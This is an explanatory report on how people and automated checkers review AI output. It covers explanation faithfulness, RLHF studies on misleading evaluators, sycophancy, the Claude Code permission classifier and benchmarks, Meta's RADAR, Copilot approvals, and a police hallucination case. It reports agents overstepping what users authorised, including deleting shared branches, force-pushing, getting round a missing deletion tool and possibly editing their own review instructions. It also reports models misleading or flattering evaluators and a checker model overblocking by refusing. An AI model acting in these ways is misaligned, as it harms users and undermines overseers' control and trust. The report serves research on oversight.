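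An explanation can contain only true statements and still give a false impression of how a system works. In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (2026), Correll, Havens and Nourani built a model that predicts whether law graduates will pass the bar exam. It predicts that every Black man will fail and everyone else will pass. They showed 83 people eight of its predictions. One group saw the candidate's profile, the prediction and a note on who had made the model. A second group also saw figures on the model's accuracy, and a third saw all of this plus profiles of similar candidates and charts of the candidate's scores.

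The explanations were correct but didn't reveal that the model used only race and gender, and the charts made it look as though the model had weighed grades and class rank. People who saw all the material agreed with the model 82.6 per cent of the time, compared with 69.5 per cent for the other two groups. They also trusted it more than the group with the least information did, and were more likely to agree with it when it was wrong. In the group with the least information, 12 of the 28 people mentioned a problem with race or gender, a larger share than in either of the other groups. Nobody in any group fully worked out how the model decided.

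The accuracy, 93.7 per cent, was also lower than it would have been if every candidate had simply been predicted to pass, which would have been right 94.8 per cent of the time.

This was a small study of one deliberately extreme model. The group with the most material also had a different kind of information from the others, so the experiment can't show whether the amount or the kind mattered. But it does show why checking whether each statement is true isn't enough. A better test is to change the candidate's race, keep everything else the same and run the model again. If the prediction changes, race influenced it, even if the charts suggested otherwise.

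An engineer can test an agent in a similar way by withholding evidence that its post relies on, such as a graph, and rerunning the investigation. If the agent reaches the same finding, the graph may not have affected its original conclusion. The graph may also have been one of several sufficient reasons, so the result justifies a closer look but doesn't settle whether the agent used the graph.

Most persuasion experiments don't examine faithfulness. For their multiple-choice questions, Steyvers and colleagues first recorded the model's answer and then asked it separately for an explanation. Marusich and colleagues told their model to give a prediction before its reasons. Neither team tested whether the stated reasons had influenced the answer. These experiments measure how readers respond to a justification, and a justification is also what a reviewer usually receives.

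### Training for approval and training for checking

Developers commonly train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and the language model learns to write answers that the second model rates highly. If people can't tell a right answer from a convincing wrong one, the training rewards both.

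Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether RLHF makes a model's wrong answers harder to catch. In one task, the model answered questions about a passage several thousand words long and argued for its answers. Thirty-five evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer, too little time to read the whole passage. In the other, ten students had ten minutes to judge whether the model's program worked, and they could run it. Neither group knew whether an answer came from the model before or after training.

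Evaluators approved more of the model's answers after it was trained, but the share of answers that were correct barely changed. Approval rose by 6.0 or 9.4 percentage points on the reading task, depending on the reward used, and by 14.3 points on the programming task. On reading questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, approval rose from 41 to 65 per cent with one reward and from 47 to 70 per cent with the other. Evaluators' comments on the reading task pointed to selective or invented evidence and subtle errors about causes.

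In the programming version, the training reward came from tests instead of human ratings. The researchers had noticed that evaluators mostly relied on simple tests, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem. The model learned to write programs that passed simple tests, which is less surprising than a reader would expect from the title.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later cast doubt on much of the evidence in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They reviewed the code and attributed a significant part of the findings largely to major bugs that made the training unrealistic and easy for a model to exploit. When they corrected the problems in one of the experiments and reran it, they found no evidence for the original claims. They argue that the original study is poor evidence that ordinary training makes models mislead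 people, though they do not dispute that training on human approval gives a model an incentive to do so.

In the meantime, *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical paper by other researchers, had presented the rise in approval as a real-world demonstration of how a flawed reward can push a model into a different style of behaviour. The paper uses the same figures, so its interpretation adds no new evidence.

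A related problem has better support: sycophancy, in which a model agrees with its user at the expense of the truth. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) summarises work by Sharma and colleagues, who examined human ratings of the kind used in RLHF and found that raters were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs. It also notes that OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model had become so flattering that it was unreliable. Flattery differs from a well-argued wrong diagnosis, but both can lead people to approve an answer that is wrong.

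Sycophancy also makes it harder to question an agent. According to *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), a model may treat a user's question as a sign that its first answer was wrong, and change its answer even when the user is mistaken. If an engineer asks "are you sure it wasn't the cache?" and the agent agrees, the engineer has learned very little. This also makes the business advice experiment harder to interpret. The models in it raised causal doubts once the researcher asked them to reconsider. Those doubts were legitimate, but a model that yields to any challenge might have raised some about a sound argument too. It is safer to ask the agent for a measurement that would differ between the two theories, because the engineer can check the measurement even if the agent is being agreeable.

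In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI tried to train models to write solutions that are easier to check. A strong model solved school mathematics problems, and a smaller model learned to judge whether the solutions were correct. The strong model was sometimes rewarded for correct solutions that the smaller model accepted and sometimes for incorrect solutions that fooled it. The smaller model kept learning from both kinds. As training went on, people with limited time became better at judging the solutions meant to help but worse at judging the ones meant to deceive. Because the method trains a model to write both clear solutions and deceptive ones, a developer would have to make sure to release the right version.

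This kind of training needs problems with known answers. Engineers know the cause of an outage they create on purpose, so a company could in principle use such outages to train an agent to write diagnoses that a weaker checker can verify. Nobody can provide a known answer to whether a rule about infusion pumps is wise, although some of the figures behind it can be checked.

### Explanations that make checking cheaper

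Danry and colleagues acknowledge that explanations can also reduce overreliance. They cite *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), in which Vasconcelos and colleagues had people solve mazes with the help of a simulated AI. According to the paper, people weigh the effort of checking against what they gain from it. When a maze was hard and the explanation made the AI's answer easy to verify, people accepted fewer wrong answers. When checking the explanation took about as much work as solving the maze, they had little reason to check.

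Some explanations are easier to check than others, which helps to reconcile the maze results with those of Marusich and colleagues. Anyone can follow a marked path through a maze and see whether it hits a wall, but an argument that a student probably failed because of frequent absences can't be checked that way, however clearly a model writes it. The earlier finding that complete solutions reduced acceptance of wrong answers is consistent with this, since a reader can check a solution step by step.

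Many explanations don't make checking easier. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which people accepted advice more readily when it was explained, but were no more accurate. The paper also reports a test of a different explanation, a chart of the AI's supposed ethnic bias. In that study, 48 people made parole decisions without help, with an AI recommendation, and with a recommendation plus the chart, in varying order.

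People agreed with the AI 58.9 per cent of the time without the bias chart and 56.6 per cent of the time with it, which was not a significant difference (p = 0.305). The chart also made the system harder to use. The recommendations were right only half of the time by design, and the researchers simulated the bias charts, so the charts did not help people decide which recommendations to reject. The agreement rate also counted right and wrong advice together, so it could have stayed the same even if a chart led people to accept more good advice and reject more bad advice.

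The study's title refers to a more positive result, a smaller gap in accuracy between decisions about Black and white candidates. The gap averaged 27 percentage points without help, 17 with the AI and 11 with the chart. But each person made 8 decisions without help, 16 with the AI and 32 with the chart, and chance produces larger gaps in smaller samples. An unbiased person who is right 60 per cent of the time would show an average gap of about 27 points over 8 decisions, 19 over 16 and 14 over 32. The researchers ran a simulation beforehand and concluded that the different numbers of decisions would not matter. On these figures, though, chance could account for the whole improvement.

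Information about uncertainty has a somewhat better record than arguments do. Marusich and colleagues report that, in their earlier work, people made better decisions when they saw a prediction with its uncertainty than when they saw the prediction alone. Questions may also help. Danry and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which an AI turned relevant information into questions instead of giving a verdict. People spotted logically flawed statements better with the questions than with either no feedback or explanations from a system that was always right.

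If the post at the booking site had been written along these lines, it would have given the finding and a confidence figure in two sentences, followed by the question "Did customer requests also double at 02:10?" and a link to the query that answers it. The four paragraphs of argument could have gone behind a second link. An engineer who opened the query would not have had to judge how well the agent had argued.

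## Measurements from software companies that review AI-made changes

Software companies have begun to measure their own review processes, partly because agents now produce more code than engineers can read. According to *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026), code changes per developer at Meta rose by 51 per cent in a year, and the company attributes more than 80 per cent of the increase to AI agents. The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell. These companies can study hundreds of thousands of real changes, far more than any laboratory experiment, but they are assessing tools that they built and in some cases sell.

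### One dangerous command in each session

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, runs commands and edits files on a user's computer. In manual mode, it asks the user to approve these actions. In auto mode, a separate AI model called a classifier makes most of these decisions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced in August that new sessions on most of its subscription plans would start in auto mode, and reported an experiment comparing the classifier with people.

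A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study in a specially built test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving it did no damage. The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6 per cent), while a classifier stopped 937 of them (89 per cent).

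In the worked example, a reviewer with about the same catch rate cost the company more than they saved. But clicking through permission prompts is a quicker and duller job than an engineer's review of one proposal, which takes $150 worth of time.

The share of dangerous commands that testers stopped also fell, from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Even the testers' early rate was below the 20 per cent minimum that Turan assumed for a tired reviewer. Fatigue may not explain the whole fall, because the testers who reached 50 prompts may have clicked faster from the start.

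The study is more realistic than the medical experiments in one respect, because each tester saw a single dangerous command among many ordinary ones. The result therefore includes any dangerous commands that testers missed because such commands were rare.

In other respects the test probably makes people look worse than they are. The code didn't belong to the testers, and nobody would have lost any work if a command had wiped the machine. A tester who assumed the test environment was disposable had little reason to object. Anthropic also doesn't report how often the classifier wrongly blocked actions in the same sessions, and a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100 per cent. The company has a commercial interest in the result. It reports that users of auto mode on its business plans ship about 25 per cent more code changes.

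In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the developer Simon Willison (2026) agreed that constant requests for confirmation don't produce safe behaviour, but he wasn't persuaded by all of Anthropic's safety claims. He pointed out that the classifier still let 11 per cent of the dangerous commands through, and asked for more independent confirmation that auto mode resists attacks hidden in the material an agent reads. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, has done some outside testing by inserting synthetic attacks into recorded coding sessions. Anthropic strengthened the classifier in response, and its miss rate on those attacks fell from 12 to 7 per cent. Apollo withheld one set of attacks so that Anthropic couldn't tune the classifier to it.

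### A person behind the classifier

Anthropic's published figures can be used to estimate how many more commands a company would stop if a person checked those the classifier allowed. The testers stopped 6 commands that the classifier allowed, and the classifier stopped 800 that the testers approved.

| | Classifier stopped it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
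| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

People caught 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, or 5.2 per cent. In the earlier formula for two checks, r1 is 0.890 and r2' is 0.052, so the two together catch 0.890 + 0.110 × 0.052, which is 943 commands, or 89.6 per cent. The classifier alone catches 89.0 per cent.

If the testers had caught the same share of the classifier's misses as of dangerous commands in general, they would have stopped about 16 of the 116. They stopped 6, so the two checks tend to miss the same commands. But human review adds little mainly because the testers catch few dangerous commands overall. Even stopping 16 would have raised the joint rate to only 90.5 per cent.

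The calculation may still overstate the pair's performance, because the testers worked without a classifier. Someone who knows that an automated check has already approved a command will probably look at it less carefully, as the radiologists did with images in which the AI had marked nothing.

If the company with 1,000 proposals had an automated check that stopped 89 per cent of the harmful ones, about $110,000 of the original $1 million in expected harm would remain. A person who caught 5.2 per cent of what was left would prevent about $5,700 of harm at a cost of nearly $200,000, and even a perfect reviewer could prevent only $110,000. At those prices, the company shouldn't pay anyone to read everything that passes. It should keep human review for the few proposals where a mistake would cost far more than $200,000. This depends on the automated check catching 89 per cent of the company's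 harmful proposals, and a check that does well on obviously destructive commands may do much worse on a plausible but wrong diagnosis.

### What people approve and what they send back

Outside the experiment, Claude Code users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts. Anthropic's earlier article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93 per cent. Careful reviewers could also have an approval rate this high. If one prompt in 200 is harmful, a perfect reviewer approves 99.5 per cent of all prompts. The testers' approval of 86 per cent of clearly dangerous commands is better evidence of carelessness.

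Users treat plans very differently, rejecting 39 per cent of those Claude submits for approval. Many of those rejections probably have nothing to do with safety, since a user may just want a different design. Nobody has planted dangerous plans to measure how many users catch. But to reject plans this often, users must be comparing them with what they wanted.

A plan is easier to judge in that way because the user knows the purpose of the work and can see whether the plan serves it. A prompt for permission to run a script gives the user much less information, since the script might tidy a folder or delete a database. People also get tired of prompts that come dozens of times a day. For both reasons, it may be better for a reviewer to approve the whole remedy once and for an automated check to compare each command with the approved plan. At the booking site, for example, the engineer would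 decide whether to double the database but wouldn't have to approve each command.

Many users have stopped answering the prompts. By June 2026, about half of the active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Sixty-two per cent had switched off permission checks at some point or told Claude not to ask again about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. Without an automated check, these users would often have no check at all.

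### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also looked for damage in real use. It examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to the use of their data. A model graded each session on two scales from 0 to 10. One measured the severity of any harm, where 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a live database. The other measured how explicitly the user had asked for the action.

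Harm of grade 7 or above that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3 per cent of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. These users were working on their own projects, so the comparison avoids the main weakness of the experiment with paid testers.

It has a different weakness, because it covers only flagged sessions. Suppose the manual and automatic modes each had 10,000 sessions, including 63 with serious harm. If the safety system flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 automatic ones, and caught every harmful session, then 6.3 per cent of the flagged manual sessions and 2.4 per cent of the flagged automatic ones would be harmful, even though the modes were equally safe. That could happen if, for example, the classifier's blocks made a session more likely to be flagged. Anthropic could rule this out by publishing harmful sessions as a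 share of all sessions in each mode.

Users also chose their own mode. Someone working on a live database may switch to manual approval because the job is dangerous, which would put more harm in the manual group however good the review was. The difference is consistent with the classifier being safer, but it doesn't show how much of the gap the classifier caused.

### Commands that depend on what the user meant

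The commands in the tester study were meant to be obviously dangerous. Other commands are harmful only because the user didn't want them. Someone who asks an agent to "clean up old branches" may mean only the copies of code on their own machine, while the agent also deletes the shared ones.

Anthropic's earlier article reports testing the classifier on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone further than the user authorised. The company collected them from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it afterwards. The classifier missed 17 per cent of them and wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of 10,000 ordinary actions. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 8 to 30 per cent. The collection also leaves out oversteps that nobody noticed, so its cases may be easier to detect than oversteps in general.

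In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but treated something the user had said as consent. For example, a user who asks to "clean up the PR" hasn't mentioned force-pushing, a command that can overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewording the classifier's instructions, but found no version whose benefits outweighed the other errors it caused.

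The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's commands but never the agent's explanations. Anthropic hides the explanations so the agent can't "talk the classifier into making a bad call". When the company included them, along with the output of the agent's tools, the classifier did worse on its test of overeager actions. Anthropic suspects the agent's framing influenced the decision, though the longer text may also have been harder to read. Hiding the agent's post at the start of the review form serves a similar purpose for human reviewers.

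Independent researchers have concentrated on unclear requests. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces AmPermBench, a benchmark of 128 requests to cancel jobs, restart services, or delete branches or old files. Each request has a clear goal but leaves open which targets the agent may touch, how far the effects may spread or how much risk is acceptable. An answer key lists the permitted targets.

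Auto mode let through 81 per cent of the actions that went beyond the answer key. More than a third of the 253 actions that changed something never reached the classifier, because auto mode allows edits to files inside the project without checking them. When the usual deletion tool was unavailable, agents achieved the same result by editing the file that recorded what existed. Even among the 160 actions it judged, the classifier missed 70 per cent of the forbidden ones and blocked 32 per cent of the permitted ones. Ji and colleagues say their deliberately ambiguous tasks differ from ordinary use, so the result doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17 per cent.

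In a November follow-up, *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) examined why the checkers miss so many forbidden actions. They ran the same tasks on newer versions of three products. Claude Code's checker approved 13 of 24 forbidden actions (54 per cent), Qwen Code's approved 28 of 35 (80 per cent) and Codex's approved 78 of 84 (93 per cent). None of the three blocked forbidden actions significantly more often than permitted ones.

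In 132 of the 143 forbidden actions, the agent broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in anything it had read. In one task, a user asks the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets. The answer key permits deleting only the user's own files, but the request doesn't mention ownership, and the checker lets the agent delete a colleague's. When the researchers added one sentence stating the permitted owner, environment and component, the checkers approved only 8 to 26 per cent of the same forbidden actions. False blocks also fell, from between 10 and 42 per cent to 2 or 3 per cent. In 384 new runs with the extra sentence, the agents attempted no forbidden actions.

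Those sentences came from the answer key, so this is the best case. Real users will forget some rules and get others wrong. Clear rules also don't help if a checker gives them too little weight. Codex's checker rated 30 forbidden actions as poorly authorised and medium risk, then approved 16 of them, usually on the grounds that the effects were small or reversible.

Using a stronger model did not remove the need for a clear rule. When Claude Opus 5.5 replaced the usual checker, Claude Code's misses fell from 10 of 24 to 1. The lower miss rate was misleading on its own, because the new model had refused all 197 requests for a detailed judgement, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. On a separate set of 224 permitted actions, false blocks rose from 23 to 134.

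Neither benchmark tested people. An outsider would not have known the missing rule either, but the person who made the request knows whose files they meant. They can say so in one sentence before the agent starts, when they are paying attention, rather than rely on noticing a colleague's name after dozens of other prompts.

### How Meta lets changes through without a reviewer

Meta's RADAR system decides which code changes can go live without anyone reading them first. A change written by an AI agent goes through five steps, and if it fails any of them, it goes to a person.

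1. RADAR checks where the change came from. Many AI changes come from runbooks, which are stored instructions for one type of job, such as removing unused code. A runbook qualifies only if its changes have caused no incidents in the past 60 days and people have seldom rejected or reverted them. There is a daily limit on how many of its changes can go through.
2. Fixed rules exclude some code altogether, including open-source code, code covered by financial-reporting law and anything that needs an additional review.
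3. A machine-learning model scores how likely the change is to cause an incident. Changes from runbooks with a strong record qualify if they are in the safest 50 per cent of all changes. Those from other AI sources generally have to be in the safest 20 per cent.
4. A language model reads the code. It looks for safe types of edit, such as formatting or extra tests, and for warning signs, such as logic errors or security flaws. It must find no warning signs and be at least 8 out of 10 confident.
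5. Automated validation checks the change before it merges, which means that it joins the main body of code. The change also waits for a set period in which a person can still reject it.

Changes written by employees follow a similar route, but by default only the safest 5 per cent qualify. Employees can merge a qualifying change immediately and have a colleague review it later. If the change also meets stricter criteria, nobody has to review it. Edits made by simple scripts that apply the same mechanical change everywhere skip the AI review, because people have already approved the script.

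Departments can adjust the thresholds. One effectively ignores the risk score for automated changes and relies on the language model. This is risk tiering, where the history of a change's source and the content of the change both determine how much review it gets.

RADAR has reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them. Adams and colleagues report that the changes RADAR reviewed had one third the revert rate and one fiftieth the incident rate of other changes. They also report that RADAR cut the median time to finish a change by "over 330%". A reduction can't exceed 100 per cent, so they may mean that changes reviewed by people took several times as long.

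### Safer review or safer changes

RADAR selects changes that are unlikely to cause an incident whoever reviews them, so the incident rate doesn't show that it reviews code 50 times better than people do. For example, it reviews the removal of unused code but leaves riskier changes, such as rewriting a payment system, to people.

Meta's description of its risk score shows how large this selection effect can be. Adams and colleagues illustrate the score with an example in which flagging the riskiest 10 per cent of changes catches 60 per cent of those that cause incidents. The other 90 per cent of changes cause the remaining 40 per cent of incidents, so a flagged change is 13.5 times as likely to cause an incident as an unflagged one, even before any review. RADAR's selection is much stricter, because it usually takes only the safest half or fifth of changes, excludes sensitive code and bars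 runbooks with a bad record. Selection alone could therefore plausibly account for the whole factor of 50.

Meta didn't assign changes to RADAR at random, as the paper notes. The paper also reports that the low rates held after Meta relaxed the risk threshold from the safest 25 per cent to the safest 50 per cent. That is reassuring, but other rules and models may have changed in the same period. The rates are also harder to interpret because they cover every change RADAR reviewed, including about 204,000 that it didn't merge. Some of those presumably went live after a person had read them, and any that never went live couldn't have caused an incident.

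Meta could measure the effect of human review by sending a random one in twenty of the qualifying changes to human reviewers and comparing the results with those for the rest. Incidents may be too rare to compare. If qualifying changes cause one incident per 100,000, a comparison group of 17,000 changes would probably have none. Reverts are more common and would reveal a difference sooner, and deliberately planted faults would reveal one sooner still.

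Even without knowing why the rate is low, Meta can use it to decide whether these changes need a human reviewer, because human review can prevent only the incidents that still get through. One fiftieth of the harm rate in the worked example is 1 in 10,000, far below the 1 in 600 at which a reviewer with a 60 per cent catch rate breaks even. If Meta's costs were similar, having people read these changes would waste money, whether RADAR reviews well or merely picks easy changes. These figures don't justify using RADAR on the riskier changes that Meta now leaves to people.

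### Changes with no approver, one or two

The team that develops Claude Code uses a similar funnel for its own product, about 90 per cent of which Claude writes. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang et al., 2026) describes the process. Claude first runs the tests, and a second agent reviews the change without having seen the earlier work. More agents then look for bugs, others vote on whether each bug is real, and a separate review looks for security problems. An unresolved finding from the bug or security review blocks the merge.

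A classifier then determines whether the change needs zero, one or two human approvals, though changes to some parts of the code always need at least one. Anthropic's employees use the new version before the public does, and the team can quickly switch off a new feature if it causes trouble. The stated aim is for most changes to merge with at most one person involved and no increase in reverts or incidents. That person can be the author, so a change may merge without anyone else having looked at it.

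From June to September 2026, the number of merged changes more than doubled, while the share that the team had to revert fell by more than 40 per cent. If the number had exactly doubled and the share had fallen by exactly 40 per cent, the team would have reverted 20 per cent more changes in total. The share could also fall because agents submit many small, safe changes, which is the same selection problem as at Meta. A revert records only a mistake that somebody noticed and undid, so a revert rate wouldn't reveal a slow-acting mistake like the infusion-pump rule.

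In one failure of the process, a change went through more than fifty rounds of AI review overnight, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026). The AI reviewer now stops after three rounds and asks the author to rethink, according to a critique of the process by a developer writing as paddo. The team also turns past incidents into test cases, and keeps a change to the reviewer only if it raises the reviewer's score on them.

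*Claude Reviewing Claude* (paddo, 2026) mainly objects that every automated reviewer is Claude, so five votes may reflect the same blind spot. It examines 51 cases in which another company's model reviewed a change after Claude had. The second model found a serious bug in 29 of them, and Claude confirmed the bugs when it checked. The author calls the numbers rough. Twelve of the 29 reviews concerned one large change, and some bugs may have entered the code between the two reviews.

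There was also no comparison with a second review by Claude, which might have found some of the same bugs. Separately, though, paddo saw the same Claude model fail the same two tests in all four runs, while a Google model passed them every time. Gorbett and colleagues found that pairing models from different families reduced shared misses only slightly, but they were testing judgements of factual claims. A team can find out which second reviewer works better on its own code by testing Claude and a model from another family on the same past bugs.

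### AI reviewers with the power to approve

Until recently, AI reviewers could comment on code changes but not approve them. When Anthropic launched a code reviewer in March 2026, *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* explained that the tool wouldn't approve changes because "that's still a human call". After Anthropic adopted the tool, the share of the company's own changes that received substantial comments rose from 16 to 54 per cent.

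On 1 September, GitHub, where many software teams store and review their code, began letting its AI assistant, Copilot, approve pull requests (proposed changes that await review). According to *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026), Copilot's approval can count towards the number a project requires. The feature is off by default. Administrators can turn it on for a whole organisation or for single projects, and can limit it to certain files. If the pull request's author adds new code after Copilot has approved it, the approval lapses.

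Five days earlier, GitHub (2026) had made it possible for Copilot to automatically review changes written by bots, including Copilot's own coding agent. A project that turns on both features could therefore have one Copilot system write a change and another approve it. If the project requires only one approval, no person has to review the change.

A proposed change can also alter the instructions used to review it. According to GitHub's documentation, Copilot takes a project's review instructions from the branch that contains the change. This lets developers try out new instructions before adopting them, but an agent could also edit the instructions in the same change that Copilot reviews. An administrator can guard against this by not letting Copilot approve changes to the instruction files.

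Limits on which files an AI can approve would also have mattered at the booking site. An AI reviewer comparing the one-line change with its description would have found nothing wrong, because the mistake was in the diagnosis. The company could let Copilot approve changes to tests and documentation but require a person to approve changes to the file that sets the number of servers.

Anthropic followed in November with *Claude Approvals*, a product that lets other companies set tiers like its own. *Claude Ship Takes Aim at the Code Review Bottleneck* (Smith, 2026) reported the launch of the package that includes it. A team writes a policy that sets how many people must approve a change to each part of the code and where Claude may approve. For example, billing code might need two people and test data only one. A rule can also depend on the size of the change or on a model's judgement of its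 risk. The product takes the policy from the project's main branch, so a proposed change can't loosen the rules that apply to it.

According to the documentation, a change can still merge without independent review in several ways. The check blocks a merge only if the team makes it compulsory in GitHub. The author can count as one of the required people. Claude's approval may also satisfy a GitHub rule that was meant to require a human colleague's approval. A policy that permits Claude to approve doesn't by itself start a review, so Claude can approve a change that neither a person nor an AI has examined. A team that wants the review to come first has to write that condition into the policy.

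## Case reports from government and engineering

Company measurements cover many changes but seldom show how a particular mistake got past the people who should have stopped it. Investigators of a single case can often find out by going back through the emails, drafts and meetings. But they can't work out how often such mistakes get through, because they don't see the failures that nobody noticed or the bad findings that reviewers stopped. They also can't rerun the events without the AI to find out whether it made the failure more likely.

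### A football match that never took place

In October 2025, West Midlands Police recommended barring supporters of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv from its match against Aston Villa in Birmingham on 6 November. The city's safety advisory group, where the council, the police, the club and others discuss an event's risks, agreed on 16 October. Its chair advised Aston Villa to give Maccabi's fans no tickets. Such bans are rare in Britain, and the prime minister publicly called this one wrong the same day.

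The Home Secretary asked Sir Andy Cooke, then chief inspector of constabulary, to examine the evidence behind the recommendation. His team collected about 200 documents and carried out 20 interviews. In a letter dated 14 January, *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups*, Cooke (2026) found that the police had given the group a written report stating that Maccabi last played in the UK against West Ham United in November 2023. No such match took place. Someone from the force told the inspectors that the claim was a hallucination (a false statement that an AI system presents as fact) from Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant.

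Guildford (2026), then the force's chief constable, traced the error in a letter to MPs. On 5 September the force's intelligence manager used Copilot to research when Maccabi had last played in the UK, and emailed the results to the silver commander, who was responsible for the detailed plan and noted the match in it. On 17 September the intelligence manager presented the match at the first meeting of the gold group, which sets the strategy for an operation. The match then went into the written report, dated 23 October, for the advisory group's meeting the next day.

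The claim went through an email, a plan, a meeting and a report in nearly seven weeks. By October it had been in the force's own plan for so long that it probably looked like something the force knew rather than a chatbot's answer. Yet it was easy to check. Hansard, the official record of Parliament, shows in *Thursday 26th February 2026* (2026) that Dame Karen Bradley, who chaired an inquiry into the ban, asked why nobody had phoned the Metropolitan Police in London about its experience of the match. A call would soon have revealed that there had been no match.

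### Errors that did not come from Copilot

The match was one of eight errors that Cooke listed in the report. The other seven concerned disorder in Amsterdam in November 2024, when Maccabi played the Dutch club Ajax.

| What the police wrote | What the inspectors found |
|---|---|
| Maccabi's last UK match was against West Ham | There was no such match |
| The Dutch police deployed 5,000 officers | Dutch commanders gave a figure of 1,200 |
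| More than 200 travelling fans had links to the Israeli military | Officers had merged several sources and stated the result as fact |
| 500 to 600 fans targeted Muslim communities | Fans targeted individuals, not residential communities |
| Those fans tore down Palestinian flags | Dutch police mentioned one flag, and official reports record three incidents involving flags |
| They seriously assaulted Muslim taxi drivers | There was one report of an assault on one driver |
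| They threw members of the public into the river | One Maccabi supporter ended up in a canal, apparently thrown in by members of a pro-Palestinian group |
| Several police officers suffered injuries | One officer suffered hearing loss |

Cooke traced only the match to Copilot. A month later, MPs on the Home Affairs Committee reported in *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026) seeing confidential evidence that some of the key claims about Amsterdam also came from a Copilot query, though they didn't specify exactly which ones.

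People made at least some of the mistakes themselves. Dutch commanders told the inspectors that they had mentioned 5,000 officers only when describing an Israeli match in Paris. Guildford later admitted to MPs that the figure for Amsterdam was a "professional assumption". Nobody recorded the video meeting where the Dutch police briefed the force. The officer who attended took notes by hand, typed them into an email eight days later and didn't keep the originals. Investigators therefore can't fully separate what he misheard from what somebody exaggerated afterwards.

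The invented match probably did little to bring about the ban. The advisory group decided on 16 October, eight days before it received the written report, and the police didn't mention the match in their spoken briefings to the group on 7 and 16 October. The claims about Amsterdam may have mattered more. The gold commander had put several of them in a letter to the group's chair on 10 October, and the MPs found that some of the questionable material in that letter came from an AI search. Cooke also points out that the inaccuracies would have been in the commanders' minds when they decided what to recommend.

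The written report still mattered because the group's chair wanted to use it to reconsider the decision from scratch. A false statement in the report could have helped keep the ban in place, even if the statement had played no part in the original vote.

### How the force came to believe its own case

Cooke concluded that **confirmation bias**, the tendency to look for and believe evidence that fits what one already thinks, had influenced both what the police told the group and how strongly they put it. The police had at first planned to let the away fans attend, but changed their position after speaking to the Dutch police and reading several official Dutch reports.

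The errors are good evidence for his conclusion. Every mistake about Amsterdam on his list made the disorder look worse or made Maccabi's fans look more responsible for it. Cooke didn't claim to list every error, but if carelessness alone had been to blame, some of those he listed would probably have favoured the fans. The claim about the river even presented a victim as an attacker, although the Dutch reports the force had reviewed contained the correct version. In Skitka's terms, the officers seem to have looked at the other evidence and given it too little weight.

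The force also heard from few people who might have disagreed. It consulted the Dutch police but not the police in other places where Maccabi had played more recently. It spoke to the Community Security Trust, a national Jewish organisation, but consulted Birmingham's Jewish community only after recommending the ban. The police had intelligence of calls among some local people to "arm themselves" against the visiting fans, but Bradley said they didn't pass this on to the group. They described the risk from the fans much more fully than the risk to them. Neither Cooke nor the MPs found evidence that antisemitism had motivated the recommendation.

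Automation bias could have produced some of the same mistakes, since an officer who trusts Copilot too much will accept an invented match. If Copilot had returned a claim that favoured the fans, an officer with automation bias would have accepted that too, while one with confirmation bias would have checked it or left it out. None of the inquiries describes such a case, so we can't tell how much each bias contributed. The invented match might have been accepted without either bias, because people seldom check dull details such as the date of an old fixture.

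### Who could have stopped the claims

The force had an intelligence structure that could have validated the material, but some of the information in the report never went through it. The commander responsible for intelligence had no part in preparing the report. When an MP asked who had signed off the decision, the Home Secretary replied that the chief constable had taken the final decision on the recommendation (Vaz, *Valerie Questions Home Secretary Statement on West Midlands Police*).

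The advisory group was the last body that could have tested the evidence before the club heard that visiting fans would get no tickets. It received a strong recommendation from an unusually large number of senior officers. Cooke thought the force had argued its case so emphatically that the group's members had little or no option but to accept it. The MPs were more critical of the group. They accepted that it wouldn't want to second-guess the police, but its members could have checked the police account of the events in Amsterdam against the public record.

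Each time the group's chair asked the police for a better explanation, they had another chance to strengthen a case they already believed in. On 9 October the chair asked for a clearer rationale, and the gold commander's letter the next day contained inaccurate claims. After the decision, the chair asked for the information and intelligence behind the risk assessment and received the report of 24 October, which was longer and contained more errors.

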